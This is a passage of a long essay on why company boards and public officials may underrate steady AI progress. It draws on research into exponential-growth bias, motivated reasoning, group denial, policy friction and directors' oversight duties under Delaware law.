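Massey and Wu describe earlier work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky that bears more directly on slow trends. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and you have to work out which side. People find four heads in five tosses more convincing than 32 heads in 60. But the strength of the evidence depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is three in the first case and four in the second. The likelihood ratios are (7/3)³ ≈ 13 and (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30, so the longer series is the better evidence. A director who thinks this way would give too much weight to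 one striking demonstration of a new AI model and too little to two years of small improvements.

Practice reduces system neglect only a little. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students each spent 20 rounds with a single set-up and learned the truth after every round. System neglect was greatest in the first four rounds but remained significant to the end, and most of the improvement came in set-ups where the balls were highly informative. A board deciding whether AI has changed its industry makes that judgement only once, and may wait years to find out whether it was right.

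### Rare events, described and experienced

People also respond differently to the same small probability depending on how they learned about it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) contrasts decisions based on a description, such as a medicine leaflet, with decisions based on experience, such as whether to back up a hard drive. People tend to give a rare event more weight than its probability warrants when they have read about it, and less when they know the risk only from experience.

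People's preferences about rare losses can change quickly with feedback. When people choose between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they at first tend to accept the certain loss, as if the rare event were more likely than it is. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, most prefer the gamble.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who faces a 1-in-20 risk ten times has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of never seeing the loss. The other 40% see it at least once in ten tries, so it looks at least twice as common to them as it is. The average frequency people observe matches the true risk, but most people see too few losses.

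Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains the description-experience gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even when sampling error is accounted for. Klingebiel and Zhu suggest that part of the gap may be sensible behaviour rather than a bias. In their two laboratory studies, people seemed to respond to how much confidence a sample justifies, and a handful of experiences justifies less confidence than an exact stated probability. The gap is well established, and Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, review more than a decade of research that found it.

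This gap could lead directors and ministers to either exaggerate or discount the risk of an AI catastrophe. Nobody has experienced one, so they know the risk only from descriptions and may exaggerate it. But they also use AI every day without disaster. If repeated experience outweighs description for them as quickly as it does for people choosing between gambles, a few uneventful years with chatbots could make them discount a written warning.

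Some people also ignore risks that are described to them. Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied how people insure against disasters, and his colleagues found that some people treat a risk below a certain threshold as zero. This can happen even if people overweight rare events on average. Suppose ten directors hear of a 1% risk. Six treat it as zero and four react as if it were 5%. The board's average is 2%, twice the real figure, but a majority would vote to do nothing.

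The period used to describe a risk can affect whether it falls below the threshold. A 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 22% chance over 25 years. About a quarter of the national security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 10% or more. At a constant rate, 10% over 24 years is about 0.4% a year, which many people would find easier to dismiss.

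### Mistakes that survive full attention

Some of these mistakes could come from limited attention. In the previous section's rare-event model, people also ignore probabilities below a threshold, but the threshold falls as the possible loss grows. Someone who treats 1% as zero would ignore it however large the loss, so a researcher could distinguish the two explanations by holding the probability fixed and increasing the possible loss.

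The effect of doubling times also fits the attention account, because they make the calculation easier and so people get closer to the answer with the same effort. The lake experiment fits it less well, because a trend line made the temperatures easier to read but didn't remove the gap between the groups, and a computer model with no shortage of attention produced the same illusion.

Better evidence comes from experiments that paid people for accurate answers. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) gave 96 students questions about compound growth, with no time limit and up to $25 for an accurate answer. Those who worked without help earned $11.33 on average. A spreadsheet didn't improve the students' results, which suggests that many didn't know how to set up the problem. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) also separated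 arithmetic errors from conceptual ones, and found people willing to pay far more for a calculator than it was worth to them.

The students could also bid for the correct answer, which would have raised their earnings by about $13.67. Their average bid was $5.70, and 86% of them overestimated how well they would do alone. Those with the strongest bias tended to be the most overconfident. These results are hard to reconcile with rational inattention, which assumes that people know roughly how much they lose by being uninformed. A director who doesn't realize she is misjudging a growth rate won't ask anyone to check it.

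These payments were small, and the penalty for bias was sometimes even smaller. Massey and Wu's students earned $11.62 on average, while perfect use of Bayes' rule would have earned them $14.23. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tried much larger rewards with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Very high stakes made the students spend 40% longer on their answers, but the answers improved only slightly or not at all. One of the four biases they tested was neglect of base rates, which resembles the system neglect in the coloured-ball experiments. The students were evidently trying harder, so lack of effort can't have been the main cause of their errors.

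When Lammers and colleagues asked people to work out growth in three-day steps, their estimates nearly tripled, though they were paid nothing extra. People may have the attention and even the ability to judge growth correctly but start with the wrong method. A busy board could correct that kind of mistake with fairly little effort if somebody on it knew about it.

### From lakes and coloured balls to AI

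No published experiment seems to have tested how company directors or public officials read charts of AI progress. Nearly all the subjects in the studies described here were students or members of the public, and they judged infections, temperatures, savings or gambles. Directors can ask staff to do the arithmetic and can argue with one another before deciding, which no subject in these experiments could do.

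Expertise may not protect board members and policymakers from misjudging gradual change. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies that found exponential growth bias in people with more mathematical training and in people with relevant experience. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, by Levy and Tasoff, estimates that about a third of Americans ignore compounding completely, and a simple graphical aid made no difference to them. AI experts also give substantially different answers when the same forecasting question is worded differently, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

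The study closest to the subject is *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024), which reports two experiments on how several hundred Americans judge AI. According to the University of Kansas's announcement (*People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*), Meikle and Bonner found that people underestimate AI's capabilities because of exponential growth bias. The announcement illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times and puts the result at more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion.

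A more important difference is that subjects in these experiments usually knew the growth rate, while nobody knows how fast AI will improve next year, and growth that looks exponential often slows. A director who predicts 24-hour tasks instead of 128-hour ones may have extended a straight line by mistake, or she may have good reason to expect a slowdown. Someone could check by asking her how long the tasks would be after four more doublings, and then how likely she thinks those doublings are. If she gets the first answer wrong, teaching her how compounding works should help.

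Meikle and Bonner found that people rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

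## The case for motivated reasoning

Inattention and poor arithmetic can't explain why someone works out where a trend leads and then rejects the answer. She may doubt that the trend will last. But beliefs can also comfort people, protect their standing or let them go on earning money as they do now, and those who favour motivated reasoning as an explanation think these benefits bias how people judge evidence. They don't usually accuse anyone of lying, because a director who reasons this way believes her own conclusion, unlike a lobbyist who knows his claims are false.

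### Adding a motive to Bayes' rule

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, describes motivated reasoning by adding one term to Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns the rule's multiplication into addition, so that

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × (*m*₁ − *m*₀).

Here *m*₁ measures how attractive the person finds it to believe the claim, and *m*₀ how attractive she finds it to believe the opposite. Her susceptibility, φ, measures how strongly these preferences affect her beliefs. She follows Bayes' rule if φ is zero, but if it is positive, she reacts as if each piece of news came with a second piece favouring the conclusion she prefers.

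Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress will hold its pace, which is −1.39 in natural log odds. A clear rise in the quarterly score, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, should add 0.41. Suppose also that her company's plan works only if progress levels off, and that this makes the last term −0.2 for each rise. Her estimate then reaches about 23% instead of 27% after one rise, and 46% instead of 74% after six.

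A director with no stake in the matter who gives each rise half its proper weight also reaches 46%, so the two directors' estimates are the same after six quarters of steady progress. Their estimates differ after a quarter without a rise. The likelihood ratio for such a quarter is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so a director who weighed it correctly would go from 46% to about 18%. The director who underweights everything falls only to 30%, while the motivated director falls to 15% because she gives slightly too much weight to welcome news, though she gives too little to unwelcome news.

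A term of −0.2 is about the size that Thaler found for party loyalty. In that experiment, about 1,000 Americans judged whether messages on nine political topics, such as crime and gun laws, were true, though the messages gave no real clue either way. They rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. Near the middle of the scale, that gap amounts to a push of roughly 0.18 in each direction. Nobody has measured whether a business plan biases a director as much as party loyalty biases a voter, or whether the bias recurs every quarter, as the example assumes. Earlier experiments also gave conflicting results on whether people learn more from good news than from bad, and some researchers think lazy thinking matters much more than motive.

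### How denial spreads through a company

Directors and managers form their beliefs among colleagues. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models members of a group who work on a joint project and all receive the same bad news. Nobody has private information, so members can't be misled by copying a colleague who seems to know more. Each member either accepts the news or explains it away, perhaps unconsciously. Those who explain it away put more effort into a failing project, but they also gain some comfort, because people enjoy looking forward to success and suffer while they expect failure.

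Suppose a manager will gain 10 if everyone continues with a good project and lose 10 if everyone continues with a bad one. A fifth of the result depends on her own decision and the rest on her colleagues'. Continuing takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. The project started with an 80% chance of being good, but news now arrives that it is bad. If she explains the news away and continues, she will lose 3, which is 1 in effort plus 2 for her fifth of the loss. Until the result is known, she also feels hope or dread equivalent to a quarter of the gain or loss she expects.

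If her colleagues face the news, they stop work. If she faces it too, she expects a payoff of zero and feels neither hope nor dread. She could instead deny it and look forward to a payoff of 10, since a person who normally faces bad news has no reason to distrust her own optimism. But that hope is worth only 2.5 to her, and she loses 3 by denying the news, so she faces it.

If her colleagues deny the news, they continue, and she will lose 8 because of them whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she lives with dread worth −2. If she denies it, she is less convinced than before, because she knows that she too tends to explain bad news away, so she falls back on the original 80%. She then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and her hope is worth 1.5. Denial therefore improves her feelings by 3.5, which is more than the 3 she still loses by it, so she joins in.

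The project is equally bad in both cases, but her colleagues' denial makes the truth more painful to face. The same company could settle into either denying bad news or facing it, and either habit would sustain itself. If everyone denies the news, each person loses 11 and gains comfort worth 1.5.

Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It happens only when colleagues' mistakes do harm. When bank staff stay optimistic about ordinary mortgages in a mild recession, their optimism helps the bank. That makes the bad news less bad, so each of them has less reason to deny it.

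Denial also tends to spread downwards. A chief executive's mistakes can cost an employee her job, while her mistakes barely affect him. Her willingness to face facts therefore depends much more on his than the reverse. The model predicts the most trouble in ventures with new and complex technology, a profitable upside and a small chance of disaster, especially if the people involved can't easily leave. An AI developer whose staff hold shares they can't sell fits that description. A software company whose product AI is about to replace could also fall into denial if everyone there keeps working on the product.

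Worse news can shock a group out of denial, but in the model it can also push a previously realistic group into denial if its members' fates are tied closely enough. Organisations therefore gain by protecting whistle-blowers in advance, even though their members may later prefer not to listen.

When Bénabou published the model, he knew of no formal study of motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relied partly on inquiries into disasters such as the loss of two space shuttles and the collapse of Enron, but such inquiries can't show how often groups in denial escaped harm. Better evidence comes from the US housing bubble. Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts who followed other industries to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. They were spending their own money, so they presumably believed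 what their industry was telling its customers. But people already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take jobs in mortgages.

### Choosing not to know

People can avoid information as well as deny it once they have it. Bénabou notes that many people refuse tests for HIV or inherited cancer risk, even where the tests are anonymous and the law protects those tested from discrimination. In two experiments, some people paid to avoid learning exactly how they ranked for intelligence or attractiveness. When experimenters assigned the ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect on the person, people stopped avoiding the information.

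The effort of processing information can't explain why someone would pay to avoid it. Avoidance can also spread between people, much as denial does. If one person's ignorance leads him to take risks that could harm a colleague, learning the truth becomes more worrying for her, and she may also prefer to find out later.

A board can avoid information by never seeking it. If no director asks for a study of how much of the company's work AI could do, nobody has to reject its findings. Outsiders will find this hard to detect, because minutes don't list reports that nobody requested, and a board that had no time to consider the study would leave the same record.

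### Politicians and unwelcome figures

The most direct evidence on decision-makers comes from Danish city councillors, who are responsible for services such as schools and elder care. Christensen and Moynihan showed councillors user-satisfaction figures for two elder-care providers and asked which had done better, which took some simple arithmetic to work out. The councillors did well when the providers were called A and B. In other versions, one provider was municipal and the other private, a choice that has divided Danish parties for more than two decades. Councillors then picked the right provider 92% of the time when the figures suited their views and 57% of the time when they didn't, compared with 50% for guessing.

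The arithmetic was no harder when the answer was unwelcome, and the question was about the figures in the table, so a councillor's earlier opinion of private care could not justify a wrong answer. These errors are therefore better evidence of bias than a politician's doubts about an AI forecast, which may be reasonable. But a councillor in a hurry might have skipped the arithmetic and guessed from his general opinion of private providers, making the same mistake without wanting any particular answer.

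In earlier experiments on the same dispute, Baekgaard and colleagues found that politicians relied more on their existing attitudes when given more contrary evidence. The experiments covered 954 local politicians, according to Quartz's *Researchers have shown that politicians don’t let facts get in the way*. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports largely the same results for ordinary voters, so the basic bias isn't peculiar to politicians.

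Christensen and Moynihan expected that having to justify an answer in writing would reduce the bias. It did among the public, but it increased the bias among politicians. The increase came entirely from experienced councillors, and those elected about a year earlier showed no effect. Among the public, people with a strong interest in politics improved the most, so the kind of person who goes into politics doesn't seem to explain the increase.

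Christensen and Moynihan suggest that politicians learn on the job to treat a request for reasons as another occasion to defend what they already think. They must constantly defend their positions, and voters may punish them for changing their minds. The comparison between new and experienced councillors was exploratory and needs repeating. If the explanation is right, it could also apply to a chief executive who defends the same strategy to investors every quarter.

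Dahlmann and Petersen, who worked on the earlier experiments, expect politicians to accept evidence eventually. They argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few Danish politicians could stay credible while denying clear evidence for years. If they are right, motivated reasoning would delay a response more than prevent it, but a delay of several years could be serious if AI keeps improving at its present pace.

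Expertise may not do much to prevent motivated reasoning. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) asked people in Austria, Germany and Britain to judge news about immigration, climate change, inequality and science. Those with higher cognitive ability were generally better at recognising the truth, even when it contradicted their views. But on the science questions, more educated people let their views influence their answers more than less educated people did.

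Bias was also greater than in earlier studies that used easier questions, which suggests that people are more biased on difficult subjects. AI is a difficult subject, and most directors and ministers are well educated, so they may be more prone to this bias. But the comparison with earlier studies is rough, and education increased bias only on a subject where educated people also held stronger opinions.

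### Why bad news is not enough

People in these experiments had a party, a reputation or a self-image to protect. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) tested the simpler idea that people disbelieve anything unpleasant. In the study, 1,521 people in the United States estimated figures such as the share of children with a form of leukaemia who survive for five years. After each estimate, they read a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and judged how likely the message was to be true. If the simpler idea were right, they should have trusted good news more than bad news.

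On average, participants in an experiment rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, a difference indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.7). The same people did show bias when they had a personal stake. They rated news that suited their party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and news that they had done better than expected in the experiment 8.5 points more likely.

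People whose first guesses were too hopeful trusted good news no more than anyone else, which suggests that optimists and pessimists weren't simply cancelling each other out. The subjects probably cared about the news, since 69% of respondents in a follow-up survey expected good news of this kind to make people happier. In another survey, with different respondents, only 36% expected people's judgment to be biased towards good news, and 30% expected the opposite.

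This undermines the popular idea that leaders dismiss AI risk because it is too frightening to think about. People seem able to accept bad news about the world, and the possibility that AI will end badly for humanity is news of that kind. To explain why a particular person rejects that possibility, we need to find what she would lose by believing it, such as her standing, her record or her money.

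Thaler asked about other people's lives, though, and an AI catastrophe would also affect the person reading about it. People who refuse medical tests are avoiding bad news about themselves, and Bénabou also assumes that people feel hope and dread about their own prospects. The findings are consistent if people distort news mainly when it concerns them personally, but nobody seems to have tested whether people respond to AI risk as news about themselves or about others.

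The evidence that money alone can bias beliefs is mixed. Bénabou cites an experiment in which people assigned to be buyers or sellers made different predictions about the same price, even though accurate predictions paid more. Thaler cites another study in which financial stakes seemed not to be enough. Bénabou also describes fund managers who traded more confidently after a good year but no less confidently after a bad one, and their trades then did worse. Fund managers' income and professional pride both depend on their results, so the study can't separate the two motives, and company directors are in a similar position.

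### Who has a stake in what

Different people would lose by accepting different conclusions about AI, so their motives could push them towards different mistakes.

| Person | Possible stake | Welcome conclusion | Mistake it would encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a company that AI could displace | Pay, and a record built on the current plan | Progress will level off | Preparing too little |
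| Investor in AI | Money already committed | AI will soon be very profitable and safe enough | Investing too much and neglecting safety |
| Official committed to a technological race | Career and political identity | AI will decide the contest, and speed is worth the risk | Rushing development and neglecting safety |
| Critic known for calling AI hype | Reputation | The latest results mean little | Dismissing real progress |
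| Advocate known for raising the alarm | Reputation and funding | Disaster is close | Supporting costly restrictions too early |

A person can have one of the incentives in the table and still judge the evidence fairly. Many people have several. For example, a chief executive whose old business is under threat but whose performance review depends on AI returns has reasons both to doubt the technology and to oversell it.

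Only the threatened director and the critic gain from underestimating what AI can do. Investors can collectively be too optimistic, as Bénabou shows in a market version of his model. Suppose investors hold something they can't yet sell, such as a stake in a start-up, when bad news arrives. If the others keep investing, the eventual price will fall further. The lower price makes new investment less attractive, but it also means that anyone who accepts the news must admit a larger loss on what she already owns. If those holdings are big enough, everyone may prefer to stay hopeful and keep investing until the crash. Investors in private AI companies would be in this position if the returns turned out to be poor.

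Motive is therefore a weak explanation for the general tendency to underestimate AI. Superforecasters had no obvious interest in slow progress, and their reputations depended on accuracy, but they were among those who underestimated progress the most. The leaders of AI companies, who had a great deal of money at stake in rapid progress, were too optimistic but came closer to the truth than the superforecasters did. Motivated reasoning is more useful for explaining why one board dismisses evidence that a similar board accepts.

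### An accusation that both sides make

People who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings accuse each other of believing what suits them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast. Six pessimistic speakers argued that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety, partly because researchers find the risks unsettling. One optimist attributed the warnings to status anxiety among men who are used to being the cleverest people around. Other optimists argued that fear of doom distracts from more concrete harms and can be used to control regulation.

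The speakers' professions did predict their views to some extent. In Koçak and colleagues' statistical model, which controls for topic, the odds that a conclusion was optimistic rather than pessimistic were about 2.8 times as high for industry leaders as for academics. A financial motive would produce this difference, but people who expect AI to go well are also more likely to build a career in it, and people inside companies may know things that outsiders don't. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds a view.

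A more specific accusation is that talk of human extinction serves technology companies by making their products sound powerful and drawing attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) finds little support for this accusation. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in both investment and worry. The tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that exaggerated the dangers of its own would invite regulation. But Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of future risks could take some attention away from present ones.

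Executives have disagreed publicly about AI risk. Some signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, while Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, was sceptical of speculative predictions about the technology. A critic could explain the signatures as marketing and Clegg's scepticism as an attempt to avoid regulation. Since self-interest can explain either position equally well, it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

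Critics could make the same accusation against Swoboda and colleagues, since one of them works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. His employer is a good reason to check the paper's arguments carefully, but it doesn't make any of them wrong. A director who hears a forecast from an AI company should treat it the same way, because the company's interest in the answer is very little evidence of how fast AI will improve.

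The podcast debate about extinction also leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking. Koçak and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the underlying disagreements to forecasts and to beliefs about causes, and only 11% to values. Present facts can't settle a forecast, so each side can keep the one it prefers for some time. Koçak and colleagues worry that these disputes could become conflicts of identity. So far, the members of Congress who take advanced AI most seriously have come from both parties. If the parties took opposite sides, politicians would have the kind of stake in the answer that distorted the Danish councillors' arithmetic.

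## The case for institutional causes

A politician who forecasts AI progress accurately and has no personal stake in the answer may still do nothing. To act, she needs time on the agenda, votes from her colleagues and money that others want, and she may gain nothing if she succeeds. Supporters of the institutional explanation argue that such obstacles stop even people who are well informed and honest with themselves. Most of their evidence comes from budgets, disaster spending and letters to city residents.

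### Long pauses and sudden jumps

In 1940 Social Security, the US public pension system, covered only 6% of elderly Americans. Over the next decade Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged Congress to expand it, advisory commissions recommended reform, and members of Congress introduced dozens of bills, 54 in 1941 alone. Expansion would even have brought in money at first, because workers pay in long before they retire. But Congress made only two very minor changes until 1950, when it raised benefits by 77% and admitted many more people. Spending then grew by 25% in one year and 37% in the next.

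*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) uses this history to illustrate a theory that the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed. A government can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so most have to wait. Once a subject reaches the agenda, a bill still needs a hearing, a vote in each house of Congress and the president's signature, and each step tends to be harder than the one before. Jones and Baumgartner call these obstacles *friction*. Friction keeps policy stable while pressure for change builds, and when the pressure finally overcomes it, the change is large.

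Suppose the need for new AI rules grows by one unit a year, and passing a law takes so much effort that a legislature acts only when the unmet need reaches five units.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet need before any action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Action taken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the need for action grows by one unit a year, but friction keeps the legislature from acting until the fifth year, when it does everything at once. Without friction, it would have acted by one unit every year. The total after five years is the same, but with friction, policy is two units short at the end of the average year. Every legislator may have known the exact size of the need throughout. Yet an observer in year four could easily conclude that they hadn't noticed it, and an observer in year five might attribute their action to whatever was in the news.

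If the need grows faster, the pause is shorter and the jump is larger. If the yearly addition doubles each year, from one unit to two and then four, the unmet need reaches seven units in the third year.

The example works only if unmet need accumulates. Jones and colleagues write a government's response to a signal as

response = benefit × signal − cost,

so a signal of one unit a year would never overcome a cost of five if each year started afresh. They compare politics to the earth's crust, where friction holds the plates together while strain builds up. But legislators with a shifting baseline would get used to last year's unmet need, and the strain would disappear without any action.

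Jones and colleagues looked for long pauses and large jumps in about 305,000 observations of American politics and share prices. They measured *kurtosis*, which is high when a series contains many tiny changes and a few huge ones. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the yearly actions in the threshold example have 3.25. With a threshold of ten units it would be 8.1, and with twenty it would be 18.

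In the American data, kurtosis averaged 6.4 for election results, share prices and newspaper coverage, where friction is low, compared with about 23 for hearings, laws and presidential orders and 72 for budgets. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction also grows towards the end of the policy process in Belgium and Denmark. The American figures don't fit this pattern perfectly, because congressional hearings changed in bigger jumps than laws did, even though a hearing is much easier to arrange. A few extreme values can also greatly affect kurtosis.

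Some budgets jump because the conditions they respond to change suddenly. In *Explaining Punctuations*, Baumgartner and Epp (2013) examined 3,581 yearly changes in parts of the US federal budget between 1947 and 2009, and counted the largest 5% of rises and the largest 5% of cuts as jumps. Disaster relief had 26 jumps and Social Security had none. Disaster relief spending follows hurricane damage, which varies widely from year to year, while Social Security spending follows the number of older people, which changes slowly. Jumps in AI policy would be harder to explain in this way, because AI capabilities have risen fairly steadily.

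### Voters who reward relief

Elections can discourage politicians from doing what they know would help. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing before one, though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. Officials who fully believe a warning may therefore still spend the money on relief.

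Rules that prevent AI accidents would be just as hard to turn into votes, because voters don't see the accidents that were prevented. But voters may care more about prevention than this suggests. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that legislators typically underestimate public support for preparation. People could favour preparation when they think about it and still forget it when they vote. If legislators have misjudged voters, though, part of the problem is a false belief that a good opinion poll might correct without any change to the institutions.

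### Why cities ignored their own results

The trials that US city departments ran on their own letters and emails provide more direct evidence, because researchers know what each department had learned. DellaVigna and colleagues explain the advantage of existing messages over new ones by separating the work of sending a message from the work of rewording it. A department needs staff, a routine and someone responsible to send a message at all, but it needs very little to reword one that already goes out every year.

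The strength of the evidence made little difference overall, but among trials that altered an existing message, departments adopted 90% of the changes with a clear positive effect and 45% of the others. Together with the paper's other percentages, this implies the following numbers of adoptions:

| | Clear positive effect | No clear positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Department already sent the message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
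| Message was new | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

The numbers are small, but departments seem to have followed the evidence when doing so was easy. When it meant starting a new routine, they nearly always dropped the message, however well it had worked. They dropped two new messages that had changed people's behaviour by more than 20 percentage points, compared with an average effect of 1.9 points. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities gained only a third of what they could have gained from their own research.

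The gap was nearly the same for online messages, so postage wasn't the reason. It was also about as large between trials in the same city, so differences in how well cities were run don't explain it either. Academics and specialists who predicted the results expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, but the actual advantage was 55 points.

Ignorance doesn't seem to be the reason either. In 15 cases city staff said, sometimes years later, that they remembered their trial's results, and they were right in 14. This comes close to showing that staff knew the results and didn't act on them, but those who had forgotten presumably didn't volunteer an answer, and some who remembered may have worked in departments that adopted the change.

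DellaVigna and colleagues also asked officials what would help them adopt a successful message. They heard from staff about 25 trials that had worked but led to no adoption, and from 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups rated priority from senior decision-makers as the most helpful, and stronger evidence and reminders as the least. If staff had just forgotten, a reminder should have been useful. But the answers don't explain why senior people gave these messages so little priority. They may never have paid attention to the results, in which case the cause was still inattention, but by senior people rather than staff.

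### What boards see and what the law requires

Boards depend on managers for information, so a director may understand AI well in general and still not know how much of her own company's work it could do. Deference to the chief executive makes this worse. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door to shareholder lawsuits*, warns that directors who never question an admired chief executive may be breaching a legal duty.

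A board can miss a large problem when each of its committees sees only part of it. Suppose AI makes a company easier to hack, upsets its staffing plans and weakens its main product, and a different committee handles each problem. If each problem has a severity of two, and committees alert the full board only at five, none will alert the board, although the combined severity is six. Recruiting directors with specialised expertise is a slow remedy. A board of eleven that fills one seat a year needs six years to replace a majority, and only 27% of directors told PwC that such expertise was very important in choosing their next director.

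The law gives directors some reason to look harder. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call these Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two grounds for a claim: the directors set up no system for reporting risks, or they consciously failed to monitor the one they set up. Either way, they must have acted in bad faith, which is much worse than carelessness. A company can excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026).

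In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the duty strictly to a risk on which the whole business depended. Three people had died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no procedure for hearing about safety problems, and managers hadn't told it about signs of contamination. The court let the suit proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable. It held that the board itself must make a good-faith effort to oversee a "mission critical" risk.

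A company that builds advanced AI, or whose product AI may soon replace, would find it hard to argue that AI isn't mission critical. Its directors therefore take a legal risk if they avoid learning about AI, which should discourage them from doing so.

The duty of oversight gives directors much less reason to act on information than to collect it. In August 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder suit over the Boeing aircraft that lost a door plug in flight in January 2024. The suit alleged that the directors had failed to act on dozens of red flags. The court held that the board had strong reporting systems and had exercised its business judgment, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that a red flag must clearly signal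 illegality or impending damage to the company. A three-point rise in an AI capability score does not meet that standard. A board that reads about AI every quarter, discusses it in good faith and decides to wait is well protected from such claims, even if it waits too long.

Shareholders rarely get far with these oversight claims. In September 2025, a Delaware court refused to dismiss one against the leaders of a company called Teligent (Jenner & Block, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, 2026). But a July 2025 trial involving Meta was perhaps the first of such a claim against a public company's director, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

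*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. In November 2026, Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reported a suit in a California federal court that accuses the board of Google's parent company of ignoring signs that the company was unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints. A judge could decide whether the training was unlawful without considering what AI will be able to do in three years.

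### What it costs an official to act

In *Import AI 410*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, describes the obstacles governments face. He imagines a senior official already dealing with a war, rising prices and several groups planning attacks. An earnest young researcher then tells her that AI may kill everyone unless she makes it her priority now.

The policymaker Clark describes has little capacity to learn about AI. Her staff are already overworked, so she must either add AI to their tasks or drop something that voters care about. The experts she consults disagree. Some call the technology hype, some say it is important but want no regulation, and others expect it to kill everyone. So far, Clark is describing limited attention and reasonable doubt.

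A policymaker still faces difficulties after she has made up her mind to act. Export controls cost a large industry money and add to international tension. A new government institute needs staff or funds that could go to other deserving causes. If she seeks voluntary commitments from AI companies, they will send far more people to the negotiations than she can and will know much more about the technology. Critics will also accuse her of serving the industry. A new law would use up most of her political favours and expose her to years of criticism.

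If everything works, the policymaker in Clark's story will have prevented or delayed a disaster that most people had never heard of and few others expected. This is harder than preparing for hurricanes, because voters know that hurricanes happen. Even the researcher in the story tells her that she has only bought some time.

Clark's official is imaginary, and Clark's company has a stake in the rules that officials write. His list of obstacles is still useful because it suggests which ones better information could reduce. A good briefing would make AI easier to understand, but it wouldn't make export controls more popular.

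Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts more weight on what policymakers believed. In June 2026, he wrote that it had been hard to convince most of them that action was needed while AI still resembled an ordinary technology. He added that the right policies would have been difficult to design even with the will to act. If he is right, many officials never weighed the costs that Clark describes.

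### A model of institutional decline

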